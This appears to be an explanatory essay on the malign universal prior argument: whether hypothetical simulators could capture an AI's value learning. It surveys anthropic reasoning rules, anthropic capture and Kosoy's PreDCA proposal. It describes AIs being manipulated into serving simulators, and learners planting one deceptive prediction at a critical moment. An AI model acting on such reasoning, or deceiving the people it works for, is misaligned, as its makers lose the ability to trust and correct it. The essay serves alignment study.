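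They then disagreed about the simulators' relative weight. Cohen estimated that it takes 18 bits to specify a universe where agents emerge, 18 for the output not to have begun before they act, 40 for them to make good guesses about the channel, 15 for them to decide to copy the input of important predictors, and 5 for them to plan a deception, for a total of 96 bits. He estimated only 30 bits for a program that picks out important predictors directly, with no agents in it that could betray anyone. Both the simulators and this program would then need the same 40 bits to find Earth's AI. If Cohen's estimates are right, the direct program outweighs the simulators by a factor of 2^66, or nearly 10^20.

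Cohen gave wide ranges for these numbers, and he later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a difference of 51. Christiano's main reply was that "important" is hard to define in a program. The simulators understand which decisions matter, so their program doesn't have to contain a definition. Christiano expected that a simpler rule than whatever Cohen used to search for important predictors would find patterns that a civilisation had made on purpose. He also objected that 15 and 5 bits together imply that only one civilisation in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

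They did not settle the question, and probably no one can without writing the programs. Cohen's point about the output tape doesn't apply to a neural network, which doesn't make predictions by running Turing machines. His point about relative weight applies better, because a learner that can easily represent the idea "people use me to make important decisions" doesn't need simulators to explain why its input comes from such an unusual place.

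### Whether simulators could model the learner

Another critic pointed out that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The simulators live inside computer programs, so they can simulate only people who use an approximation of it. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and the simulators' own universe is slow. The critic concluded that the simulators can influence the universal prior, but not any predictor they can reason about.

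Self-reference makes this worse. If the simulators run a learner that considers every program, one of those programs simulates their own universe, including the simulators running the learner, and so on. Each level runs slower than the one above because it also has to simulate many irrelevant galaxies. By the time the simulation reaches the output the simulators want to control, they may already have produced it.

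A defender of Christiano's argument replied that people often influence processes they couldn't carry out themselves. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and can exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without building a copy of the government. Chess programs handle a similar regress by using cruder models of the players at deeper levels, and they still play well. The critic worried that in this case small errors might grow from level to level until the simulators' message was lost. Neither side had a mathematical model that could settle the question.

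A civilisation with a much bigger computer could exactly simulate a learner with limited computing power. However, if the learner can consider only programs that it has time to run, it will never consider one that runs long enough to produce a civilisation. It loses this protection when it starts to reason about slow universes without running them, as physicists do when they use a few equations to draw conclusions about stars.

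### A learner that doesn't expect to be a machine

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes how he came to accept part of the argument. He had thought that if the universal prior assigns a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should believe we probably are in one, so nobody is being deceived. He calls the universe where someone uses the prior "Predictoria" and the simulators' universe "Adversaria".

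He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the learner is a machine somebody built. Under that prior, the input could equally come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. That it comes from a robot on an inhabited planet is then a coincidence that needs explaining, and Adversaria explains it, because simulators are interested only in places where someone makes decisions. We know that any reasoner about our universe has to be a physical part of it, so we don't find this surprising and don't need Adversaria. Wyeth compares the learner to someone who thinks that being a person rather than a rock is so unlikely that a personal God must have arranged it.

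In the table above, the 300 bits represent this surprise. Wyeth concludes that the argument depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than a pointer to one learner in Predictoria. He can't tell which description is longer, but he doubts that the pointer is much longer, because intelligence should be easy to describe given the physics of a universe full of it.

Wyeth remains sceptical because the simulators can succeed only if many conditions hold. Adversaria must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment may be long. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have plenty of computing power, and coordinate with any rivals. Predictoria must be computable, and its learner must be able to reason about Adversaria.

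These hypotheses should also become somewhat less plausible over time. A complete hypothesis has to specify when the simulators intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. For instance, there are fewer than 2,048 descriptions of 10 bits or less, so moments that can be described this briefly are rare in a long history. A learner that passes them without an intervention should eventually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth admits that this could take many years, and that the fear may be strongest around important moments, which are when value learning would matter. Overall, he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

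Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to the approximations a real robot would use. A commenter suggested a learner that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, since it has similar error bounds. Others replied that such a limit would usually exclude our universe, which takes far too long to simulate. The learner would have to rely on some other, more efficient program, which might have goals of its own. That program could keep its average error low and still make one false prediction when an error would do the most harm.

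### Learners with limited computing power

Kosoy argues in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior. In her story, a being wakes up inside a chalk circle in a magical world. Seven wizards have summoned it to save them, and it strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon masters the physics of this world, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a lump of water in the sea. So it studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what such life would want to simulate. It concludes that simulators would be especially interested in its own point of view, and that they must therefore be the ones who really summoned it. It then sets out to do what they want.

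The being's goal is a causal pointer, like "whoever built me", and the wizards meant it to refer to themselves. Kosoy identifies three ingredients that make the pointer go wrong. First, the being prefers simple explanations. Second, its hypotheses are about its own observations, so they have to explain why it sees the world from one particular place. Third, it is clever enough to work out roughly what other universes contain without simulating any of them in full. Every powerful AI needs the first ingredient, and relying on an AI to lack the third would be unsafe because the AI might improve. Kosoy would therefore change the second, and a later section covers her alternative. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agrees that Solomonoff's method isn't essential and that a more general argument can replace it.

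A commenter replied that people don't reason like this being. He said no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family, because he cares about the people in front of him and not about an abstract category like "my summoner". An AI that learned from examples might become attached to its makers in the same way. Kosoy answered that people do strange things when they expect heaven or hell to follow. If the commenter were sure that simulators would send his family to heaven if he stabbed them and to hell if he didn't, the stabbing might seem as reasonable to him as surgery. The commenter said he couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent sure of any such argument.

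The commenter also proposed that an AI could look for plans that seem good whichever description of its makers it uses, or stop and ask a human when the descriptions conflict. Kosoy thought that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything, and that one that ignored small conflicts would follow the malign hypotheses, because they would seem astronomically more likely than the honest one. The second objection assumes an answer to the comparison that Christiano and Cohen couldn't settle. If the honest hypothesis keeps even a tenth of the weight, a cautious AI has a good reason to stop and ask before it fills space with crystals.

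## Which assumptions about self-location favour the real creators

An AI that has exactly the same evidence as simulated copies of itself has to decide how likely it is to be one of them. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. Depending on the rule, the same evidence could make the AI almost certain that its real creators are running it, or almost certain that they aren't. The rules come from debates about human observers, who may be in the same position.

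### The simulation argument

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that technologically mature civilisations could easily simulate their ancestors, assuming that a suitable computer program would be conscious. He estimates that simulating all the thinking in human history would take at most about 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could do this in one second with a millionth of its processing power.

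Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to maturity, f_I the fraction of the survivors that want to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity, one mature civilisation in a hundred wants to simulate observers like us, and each of those runs a million simulations, then f_sim, the fraction of observers like us who are simulated, is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Since N, the number of simulations each runs, could be far larger, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature civilisations want to run such simulations, or almost all observers like us are simulated.

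*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) illustrates a flaw in the formula with two civilisations. One has ten early inhabitants and later runs a thousand simulations of them, and the other has a billion early inhabitants and runs none. The formula implies that 500 out of 501 observers are simulated, but the true share is about one in 100,000. The formula works only if civilisations that run simulations have early populations about as large as those that don't.

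Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from f_sim to a belief about ourselves. If x percent of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and our own experiences give us no evidence about whether we are, we should be x percent confident that we are simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that x percent of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Someone who hasn't been tested for it should be x percent confident of carrying it.

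The principle covers people with quite different experiences, but an AI whose copies receive exactly the same input needs only the easiest case, where nothing distinguishes the observers. However, the principle applies only once the fraction of observers who are simulated is known, and an AI on Earth doesn't know whether anyone is simulating it. It therefore also needs a rule for weighing worlds that contain different numbers of copies.

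### Three rules for an uncertain observer

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells an observer to reason as if it were a random member of its reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells it to favour worlds that contain more observers with its evidence. In Carlsmith's notation, pr(O) is the prior probability of a world O, n(O) is the number of observers in O who have your evidence, and r(O) is the number in your reference class. The new probability p(O) is proportional to

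SSA: pr(O) × n(O) / r(O)

SIA: pr(O) × n(O)

Both rules then divide each world's probability equally among the observer-moments in it that have your evidence. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of an observer's life. Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory* suggests that a mind running on a faster computer may have more of them per second, so simulators might be able to increase the count without making extra copies.

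Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they create one person in a red jacket. If it lands tails, they create one person in a red jacket and a million in blue jackets. You wake up in the dark. Under SIA, you are almost certain of tails, because that world has a million more people in your position, while under SSA you stay at 50 percent. Then the light comes on, and your jacket is red. Under SIA, you return to 50 percent, because each world has one person who sees a red jacket. Under SSA, you become almost certain of heads, because a random person in the tails world would almost certainly have a blue jacket.

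Bostrom's main argument for SSA is that science needs something like it. In a big enough universe, somebody makes almost every possible observation, including misleading ones that arise by chance. A scientist can't rule out any theory of such a universe by asking only whether it predicts that somebody will see certain data. She also has to ask what fraction of observers would see those data.

The best-known problem with SSA is the doomsday argument. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and other evidence gives the smaller number a probability of 10 percent. If all humans are in the reference class, finding yourself among the first 200 billion is a thousand times as likely in the smaller world. SSA therefore raises the probability of early extinction from 10 percent to about 99 percent. Carlsmith gives a stranger case: a boulder is rolling towards a puppy,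 and you resolve to create a trillion people if it doesn't swerve. Under SSA, you should now expect the boulder to swerve, because otherwise you would be a very unusual person. An AI that reasoned like this might try to control events by making such resolutions.

Carlsmith prefers SIA, mainly because it doesn't need a reference class. It counts only the observers with your evidence, so it also avoids the doomsday argument. Its best-known problem is the presumptuous philosopher. In this thought experiment, physicists have two equally good theories, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion, and they are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times as likely. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable but thinks SSA has worse problems.

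A third rule, UDASSA, applies the universal prior to observers as well as worlds. The name is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", and Wei Dai suggested the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s. If K(w) is the number of bits needed to describe a world w, and K(i | w) is the number needed to find observer i in it, then

P(you are observer i in world w) is proportional to 2^(−K(w) − K(i | w))

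The main argument for UDASSA is that anyone who prefers simple hypotheses about the world should also prefer simple hypotheses about their place in it. UDASSA also has a technical advantage in worlds that contain infinitely many people with your evidence. SIA breaks down in these worlds because you can't divide a probability equally among those people. UDASSA gives so little weight to people whose location takes a long description that the total stays finite.

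A drawback of UDASSA is that it gives identical people different probabilities for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with them. Suppose two people wake up in identical rooms with the numbers 1 and 2 on the outside of the doors, and the second number takes one more bit to write. Under UDASSA, each should be two thirds confident of being in room 1. A bet that pays 30 dollars in room 1 and loses 50 in room 2 looks profitable to both of them, but if both accept it, they lose 20 dollars between them. UDASSA also has the universal prior's problems with computability and the choice of programming language.

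### One real AI and 999 copies

The following illustration uses invented numbers. The prior probability is 0.9 that there is one real AI and nobody simulates it, and 0.1 that there are also 999 simulated copies with exactly the same evidence. In the UDASSA row, finding a simulated copy takes 10 more bits than finding the real AI, which is about the number of bits needed to pick out one of a thousand.

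| Rule | Weight on being the real AI | Weight on being a copy | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all copies in the class | 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.9001 | 0.1 × 999/1,000 = 0.0999 | 0.10 |
| SIA | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0.1 × 999 = 99.9 | 0.99 |
| UDASSA | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0.1 × 999/1,024 = 0.098 | 0.09 |
| SSA, with only real AIs in the class | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under SSA with all copies in the class, the AI does not change the probabilities of the two worlds. It favours the real makers only because the prior did, and with a prior of 0.9 for the world with copies, it would be about 90 percent sure that it was simulated. SIA is more dangerous if somebody is trying to influence the AI, since simulators can increase its confidence that it is simulated by running more copies. With 999,999 copies, the AI's probability of being simulated rises to 0.99999 under SIA but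 stays at 0.10 under SSA.

The UDASSA result depends on the assumption that each copy takes more bits to locate than the real AI. Christiano's argument about the universal prior suggests the opposite, because a description of the AI's input that goes through simulators interested in important decisions may be shorter than one that goes through the real world. If each copy took 10 fewer bits than the real AI, UDASSA would give a probability of about 0.99999 that the AI is a copy. If each took 10 more bits, UDASSA would give a lower probability than Bostrom's indifference principle does. Even an AI that knew for certain that the 999 copies existed would put the chance of being one of them at only 49 percent.

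SSA also gives a different answer if the reference class includes observers who are not in the AI's situation. Suppose the civilisation that runs the 999 copies has 9,000 other members in the class, all of whom know they are not this AI. Only a tenth of the class in that world has the AI's evidence, so the probability of being simulated falls to about 0.01. Carlsmith similarly points out that mature civilisations may have so many ordinary citizens that, under SSA, our not being one of them is evidence that such civilisations don't exist.

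*Simulation expectation* (Thomas, 2021) argues that the probability of being simulated is high if the expected number of simulated observers per real one is high, without assuming that most observers are simulated. For example, an AI might not know whether its world contains 999 simulated copies of the original AI or none. By the indifference principle, if the copies exist, the AI is 999 times as likely to be a copy as to be the original. Averaged over both possible worlds, its odds of being simulated equal the number of copies it would expect if it assumed that it was real. If, on that assumption, it gives the copies a 10 percent chance of existing, it expects 99.9 of them, so the odds are 99.9 to 1, the same as under SIA.

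SSA avoids this conclusion, but an AI that follows SSA and assumes it is real must raise its confidence that there are no copies from 90 to 99.99 percent. Carlsmith doesn't think we have to accept Thomas's conclusion, but warns that people who assume they are real may not be entitled to keep all their ordinary beliefs about how many simulations there are.

The AI may also be unsure which rule is correct. If it gave SIA and SSA equal weight and averaged their answers, it would put the chance of being simulated at about 55 percent.

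### What each answer does to a mixture of values

If all 999 copies answer to faithful copies of the makers, as in world B, even a 99 percent chance of being simulated does no harm, because the real and simulated makers want the same things. It becomes a problem if the copies answer to altered people whose real aim is to fill space with crystals, like the mumans in the earlier example.

Suppose the AI scores each goal from 0 to 1 according to how much of the universe serves it, and multiplies each score by that goal's probability in the table. If each score rises in proportion to the share, the whole universe goes to the more probable goal, which is the human one under SSA or UDASSA and the crystals' under SIA. If the scores have diminishing returns and rise with the square root of the share, the AI divides the universe. The crystals then get about 1.2 percent under SSA and 0.9 percent under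 UDASSA, and human beings get about one part in ten thousand under SIA.

These results depend heavily on the scale. If the crystal goal can score up to 20 instead of 1, it wins under SSA even with a probability of 10 percent, at least when the scores are proportional. None of the rules for self-location determines how to compare one species' satisfaction with another's. Designers would have to settle that separately unless one of the species had a probability of exactly zero.

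### Leaving simulated AIs out of the reference class

SSA can give that zero if its reference class contains only real AIs. Designers could stipulate such a class, but the AI would then ignore observers who have all of its evidence. Designers would also have to remove the copies from n. Otherwise, in the world with copies, n is 1,000 and r is 1, so the "fraction" is 1,000 and SSA favours that world as strongly as SIA does. Carlsmith generally assumes that everyone with your evidence is in your class, and expects further complications for SSA when that isn't so.

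Bostrom allows the reference class to vary. *Observation Selection Theory* describes a machine that tosses a coin and creates one black-bearded person if it lands tails, or one black-bearded and one white-bearded person if it lands heads. They spend an hour in the dark before they can see their beards. If all the observer-moments are in one class, a person who discovers a black beard should give heads a probability of one third. Bostrom prefers to put people who have seen their beards in separate classes, because they have different information about the coin, and this gives heads a probability of one half.

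That justification doesn't help here, because the real AI and its copies have the same information. Carlsmith objects to it even in Bostrom's own cases. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a million people all get red jackets or only one does. Someone who sees that their own jacket is red should be nearly certain that everybody has a red one. But SSA stays at 50 percent if the reference class includes only people who know they have red jackets. Bostrom also compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, about which reasonable people can disagree. On that view, a designer may be allowed to leave out simulated AIs, but has no argument to offer someone who includes them.

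In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson argues that the two groups may have different evidence, which is a better reason to treat them differently. On some theories, a person who sees a dagger has evidence that a simulated person looking at a simulated dagger lacks, even if their experiences feel identical. On another theory, associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, evidence consists of what happens to our sense organs. A simulated person has no eyes, so evidence about one's eyes would rule out being simulated. Weatherson concludes that we may, but need not, be confident that we are human even if most human-like beings are simulated.

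Weatherson also argues that indifference can't apply to every property. Suppose you have had an experience that nobody else has had, and define a "suman" as a human who has had it or a simulated person who hasn't. If nearly everyone is simulated, nearly everyone is also a suman. Applying indifference to both properties would make you confident that you are a simulated suman, and therefore that you never had the experience, even though you know you did. Bostrom (2005) replied to both lines of criticism in *The simulation argument*, and Thomas tentatively answers the worry about evidence. The suman argument depends on an experience that only one observer has had, so it doesn't help an AI whose copies share every input.

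The argument about evidence is more relevant, but it is hard to build into a machine. A program can respond only to the bits it receives, and each copy receives the same bits as the real AI. If the program assigns a high probability to its makers being real, all 999 copies will wrongly do the same. Designers on Earth might accept this, since they are building the real AI and its answer is the one that affects them. They would then be choosing the reference class for its results, and the theory of evidence would have little influence on the choice.

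### Acting as if nobody is simulating the AI

An AI could accept that it is probably simulated and still behave as if it were real. Suppose it wants people to flourish, and a real AI can affect a billion times as much as a simulated one. Under SIA it has only a 1 percent chance of being real, but after weighting by probability, about ten million times as much is at stake if it is real. It should therefore choose the action that works best if it is real.

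The reply assumes that less is at stake in a simulation, but simulators can raise the stakes by promising rewards. Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for influencing an AI through its uncertainty about whether it is simulated. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, it should simulate AIs that have taken over their worlds and give ten real planets to each one that spares its humans. By sparing Earth, an AI that wants paperclips would lose one planet if it is real and gain ten if it is simulated. The offer is attractive if the probability of being simulated is above one in eleven, or 9.1 percent. With the odds in the table, an AI using SSA would accept, and one using UDASSA would narrowly refuse.

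Updateless decision theory, which Dai also proposed, generalizes the original reply. An ordinary agent updates its probabilities on what it has seen and then chooses an action. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible input, and judges it by the probabilities it had before any input arrived. The real AI and its copies run the same program on the same input, so they all follow the same policy.

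In the illustration, let V be the good that a helpful policy does through the real AI, and S the good it does through each copy. Its expected value is

0.9 × V + 0.1 × (V + 999 × S) = V + 99.9 × S

If V is a billion times S, the copies hardly matter. The AI doesn't have to decide whether it is one of them, so it doesn't need to choose between SSA and SIA. Carlsmith likewise suggests that some puzzles about SIA, in which an agent's later choices conflict with what it would have committed to earlier, are problems for decision theory and not reasons to change one's probabilities.

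But V and S measure how well the policy serves a goal that the AI already has. The commenter who described the mumans pointed out that a value learner doesn't have a goal yet. The simulators are trying to influence the process it uses to discover its goal, and the calculation can't begin until that process has finished.

Designers might try to avoid this by having every AI score the whole world by its own makers' values. If the policy is to serve human beings, the real AI's makers give the result a score of 1 and the mumans give it 0. If the policy is to make crystals, the scores are reversed, because the real AI follows the same policy and fills the real universe with crystals. The low stakes inside the simulation therefore no longer protect anyone.

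If the designers add up the scores of all the AIs, the human policy gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the crystal policy gets 0.1 × 999 = 99.9. If they average the scores within each world, the human policy gets 0.9001 and the crystal policy 0.0999. These are the SIA and SSA weights in the table. The updateless approach lets an AI with a known goal ignore the dispute between SIA and SSA, but for a value learner the dispute becomes one over whether to add or average values.

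An updateless agent also has trouble learning from experience, because it judges policies by its original probabilities. It may keep obeying imaginary lizards long after its evidence has ruled them out. One proposed remedy requires that, for any number n, the agent eventually behaves as if it had started with the probabilities it would have after its first n inputs. This would stop the agent from obeying lizards whose existence implies false predictions, but not mumans, whose existence implies correct predictions of every input until the decisive moment.

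### Defining "ignore simulations"

Designers who want the AI to disregard simulations have to tell it which hypotheses to exclude. They could delete every hypothesis in which a computer runs a model of the AI's makers. In the illustration, this would remove the whole world with 999 copies, including its real AI and real people. It would also remove an ordinary Earth where engineers had tested the AI on a detailed model of its users.

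A more careful rule would keep such a world and exclude only the places where simulated creators type. The AI would then need to test whether a person exists directly in physics or inside a computer, so designers would have to define what it means for a piece of matter to run a program. Defining this is at least as hard as finding agents in a world model.

Bostrom expects simulators to save computing power by leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, representing distant stars crudely, and filling in details when somebody looks through an electron microscope. If the AI could see the simulators' program, a test for missing details might detect these shortcuts. But it would miss a faithful simulation, and one altered only in people's brains.

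The structure of the program is also an unreliable guide. A rule that rejects any hypothesis in which one universe contains a computer running another could reject real people and accept altered ones. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so a programmer can take an accurate description of Earth and run it inside a second program, which the rule would reject. A programmer might also rewrite a simulation of altered people as a single program with no visible outer universe, which the rule would accept.

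Designers could instead define the bad hypotheses by the simulators' purpose. A sketch of such a definition, in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the probability a learner gives to the real world with the probability it gives to a world in which an adversary simulates all the learner's observations in order to influence it. The adversary will do this only if it expects to gain influence, so the definition also has to specify what would happen if the learner reasoned differently, which the sketch does not formalise. The sketch also assumes that we already know which world is real, although the AI would need the definition to find that out.

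The same discussion raises a simpler objection, that an agent that suspects its beliefs are working against it can't decide on that basis to act independently of them, because the suspicion is also a belief. This is a good objection to an AI that makes the decision itself. It has less force against designers who make it in advance, because they can rely on their own confidence that they are real. If they are wrong and live in world C, an AI that obeys the rule won't serve them. It will look for unsimulated makers, and may find people on the original Earth whose values differ from those of everyone who worked on it.

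## Locating the creators by their causal role in building the AI

In Kosoy's story, the summoned being served the wrong masters because its hypotheses had to explain why it saw the world from one particular place, and the existence of simulators was a short explanation. She proposes instead an AI whose hypotheses describe the whole universe, with the AI as one program among many. It can then identify its makers by working out which agents could have prevented it from existing, which Kosoy calls precursors. In her 2022 proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), the AI finds the precursors, rejects hypotheses in which some of them look like simulators, and serves the human ones.

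### Hypotheses about the whole universe

PreDCA relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. In most formal models of AI, a fixed line separates the agent from its environment, and each hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe. The laws of physics alone can't predict these observations, because they describe particles and fields. A complete hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into the pixels of a particular camera, and these rules are very complicated.

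In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes an AI with a towel over its camera. Every pixel is black, and the AI considers the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever this is so. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since physics gives that camera no special role. But for a learner that describes the world through its own pixels, "all pixels are black" is a very short condition, so the absurd hypothesis is only slightly longer than the sensible one.

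A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules. The AI knows its own source code, so it searches the universe that the hypothesis describes for places where that code runs. The AI should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the AI can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

This removes the simulators' main advantage. In the earlier comparison of program lengths, the honest program used 300 bits to pick out one keyboard, while the simulators' program used only 40. Without those bits, the honest program is 10,000 bits long and the simulators' is 10,138, so the honest one now has 2^138 times as much weight.

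In those figures, the simulation hypothesis still includes a description of Earth's universe. A hypothesis that describes only the simulators' universe could be much shorter if the simulators run so many worlds that Earth is among them. Kosoy and Appel expect such a hypothesis to have little influence if it implies that the AI's code runs on nearly every possible input, because then every outcome occurs regardless of what the AI chooses. They still think malign simulation hypotheses are possible under physicalism, though without an overwhelming advantage, so PreDCA includes a filter against them.

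### Which programs a universe runs

To find its own code, or a person, the AI needs a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. The possible physical states form a set Φ. Each element of a second set, Γ, lists a result for every program under consideration. Most of these lists are wrong. For example, one might give 63 as the result of 7 × 9, and another 42.

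*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) explains the definition with the example of 7 × 9. α is the set of all lists compatible with everything that happens physically. If every list in α gives 63, something in the universe depends on the answer, such as a calculator's display or 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, so the universe runs the computation. If α also contains lists that give 16 and 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, and the universe doesn't run the computation.

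The definition requires an infra-Bayesian AI, which represents its uncertainty about the results of computations with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The AI doesn't rank these distributions by likelihood, and it chooses the action with the best worst case across them. With a single distribution, Kosoy and Appel's method gives the useless result that every universe runs more or less every program.

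Their bridge transform turns a hypothesis Θ about Γ and Φ into a belief about which programs are running. Consider a probability distribution over triples (y, α, x), where y is the correct list of results, α is the set of lists compatible with physics, and x is the physical state. The transform of Θ includes this distribution if it meets two conditions:

1. The correct list y always belongs to α.
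2. Take any rule that replaces lists with other lists, apply it to y, and delete the cases in which the new list falls outside α. What remains is a belief about lists and physical states that Θ allows.

The second condition means that we can change any result on which nothing physical depends, and the hypothesis must still allow the outcome.

The transform has a simple form for one program that outputs 0 or 1, if the AI knows how each output would affect the physical world but has no idea which output is correct. The probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the AI's predictions for the two outputs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.1 if it is 0. The distance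 is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8, so there is at most a 20 percent chance that the program isn't running. If the lamp is equally likely to be on for either output, d is zero and the lamp is no evidence that the program runs.

### How well a program pursues a goal

A universe runs countless programs, and the AI has to work out which are agents and what they want. Kosoy measures how well a program pursues a utility function U by comparing it with policies chosen at random:

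g = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well by the standard of U)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program, g is 10.

Any behaviour gets a high g for some contrived goal, so Kosoy penalises goals with long descriptions. Suppose a shop sells 64 kinds of fruit and vegetables, 16 of them red, and a customer picks ten items that are all red. A random customer would do this with probability (1/4)^10, so g for "pick red things" is 20. If that goal takes 8 bits to describe, its score is 20 − 8 = 12. The goal "pick exactly these ten items in this order" has a g of 60, but it takes about 60 bits to describe, so its score is about zero.

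The penalty deals with one of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which a person's goal is to do whatever she actually does. It doesn't rule out that she is anti-rational, like Boris with his coffee. The measure has a built-in normative assumption that agents tend to do what serves their goals.

Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) replies that the Sun doesn't have a perfectly defined centre of mass either, since it isn't clear which particles belong to it, but astronomers still use the concept. Kosoy adds that anyone who asks whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have more or less definite values.

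A harder problem is whether behaviour determines the utility function even for an ideal agent. Kosoy conjectured that it nearly does. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the utility function in situations that the best policy never reaches without changing behaviour. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can change the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never takes. Another reader found a counterexample for a different class of utility functions. This matters because an AI that serves someone will bring about situations that the person's own actions would never have reached.

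Another objection in the same discussion is that a short program might get a low score for agency even if it pursues a goal extremely well by running for an extremely long time, because the score can't be much higher than the program's length. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version to take computing time into account.

### Finding and sorting the precursors

PreDCA has five steps:

1. In each hypothesis, find all the agents that are precursors of the AI.
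2. Classify each precursor as benign, malign or irrelevant.
3. Discard every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.
4. In each remaining hypothesis, combine the utility functions of the benign precursors.
5. Combine the results from all these hypotheses, and choose a policy accordingly.

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed a policy that prevented the AI's source code from running. The programmer who launched the AI is a precursor, but so is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. Distant aliens who could have invaded Earth also qualify. If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators qualify because they could have switched it off.

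The definition gives no usable answer when a hypothesis already implies what a person does. Suppose a hypothesis implies that Maria launches the AI at noon. To find out whether she is a precursor, the AI has to consider what would have happened if she hadn't launched it, which contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, such as one in which Maria types something at noon. Versions that leave her choice open give a sensible answer.

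Agents that exist only because of what the AI does can't be precursors, so an AI gains nothing by creating an agent that is easy to please. It also gains nothing by changing what people want, because it serves them as they were before it changed them.

In the second step, humans count as benign, and animals and earlier AIs that belong to ordinary history count as irrelevant. A precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI counts as malign. To tell these apart, the AI could use g and the amount of computing power an agent has, since a civilisation that simulates planets needs a great deal of both. Kosoy also suggests giving the AI information about other AIs and a rough model of humans based on neuroscience. The classifier only has to recognise at least one precursor as malign in most of the malign hypotheses, by weight.

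For the last step, the AI could put the utility functions from different hypotheses on a common scale, but somebody has to choose the scale. Kosoy's alternative is to let the hypotheses vote on a policy, with votes in proportion to their prior probability. The method she has in mind compares policies in pairs, so a utility function with a maximum of 20 has no advantage over one with a maximum of 1.

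### Picking out the user

As described so far, PreDCA serves every human precursor, and these could include everyone's ancestors and perhaps some earlier hominids. Kosoy therefore adds a rule for finding the user, the person who works with the AI.

The rule depends on how much one agent affects another. To measure this, the AI imagines that the first agent acts at random and calculates the mutual information between those actions and what the second agent observes, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the AI prints one of 64 symbols at random, a person who reads the screen learns 6 bits, while a colleague in the next room who hears only the computer's fan learns almost nothing.

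The AI then considers two causal cones. One starts at the AI's origin and contains everything the AI can affect from then on. The other contains everything that can have affected the AI by a later time t. An agent in the overlap has been affected by the AI and has affected it in return. If the user reads the AI's first line and answers within ten seconds, she is in the overlap when t is ten seconds. A colleague who hears about the conversation at lunch and sends a suggestion might enter it after an hour, and aliens four light-years away can't enter it for eight years. The nearest precursor is the agent who enters the overlap first, in this case the user.

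The influence is uneven, because the user can see every symbol the AI prints but the AI's sensors record only part of what happens in her brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t so that only the user should be in the overlap, and selecting the agent that meets the highest threshold for mutual information. Designers would also have to make sure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent, a danger Kosoy compares to *The Fly*, a film in which an experiment merges a scientist with an insect.

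She thinks the malign filter is still needed with this rule, because simulators could make a malign agent the user. The muman in the earlier example sits at the keyboard and answers within ten seconds, as a human user would.

### PreDCA in the four worlds

The table covers the case where designers on Earth have written a classifier that recognises humans, and the simulators in B and C are not human.

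| World | Main precursors | PreDCA with the human classifier | Nearest-precursor rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary Earth | Human beings, animals, earlier AIs | Serves human beings | Serves the user |
| B: a faithful simulation | Simulated humans and the simulators | Discards the hypothesis | Serves a simulated user with the same values |
| C: an altered simulation | Altered people and the simulators | Discards the hypothesis | Serves an altered user |
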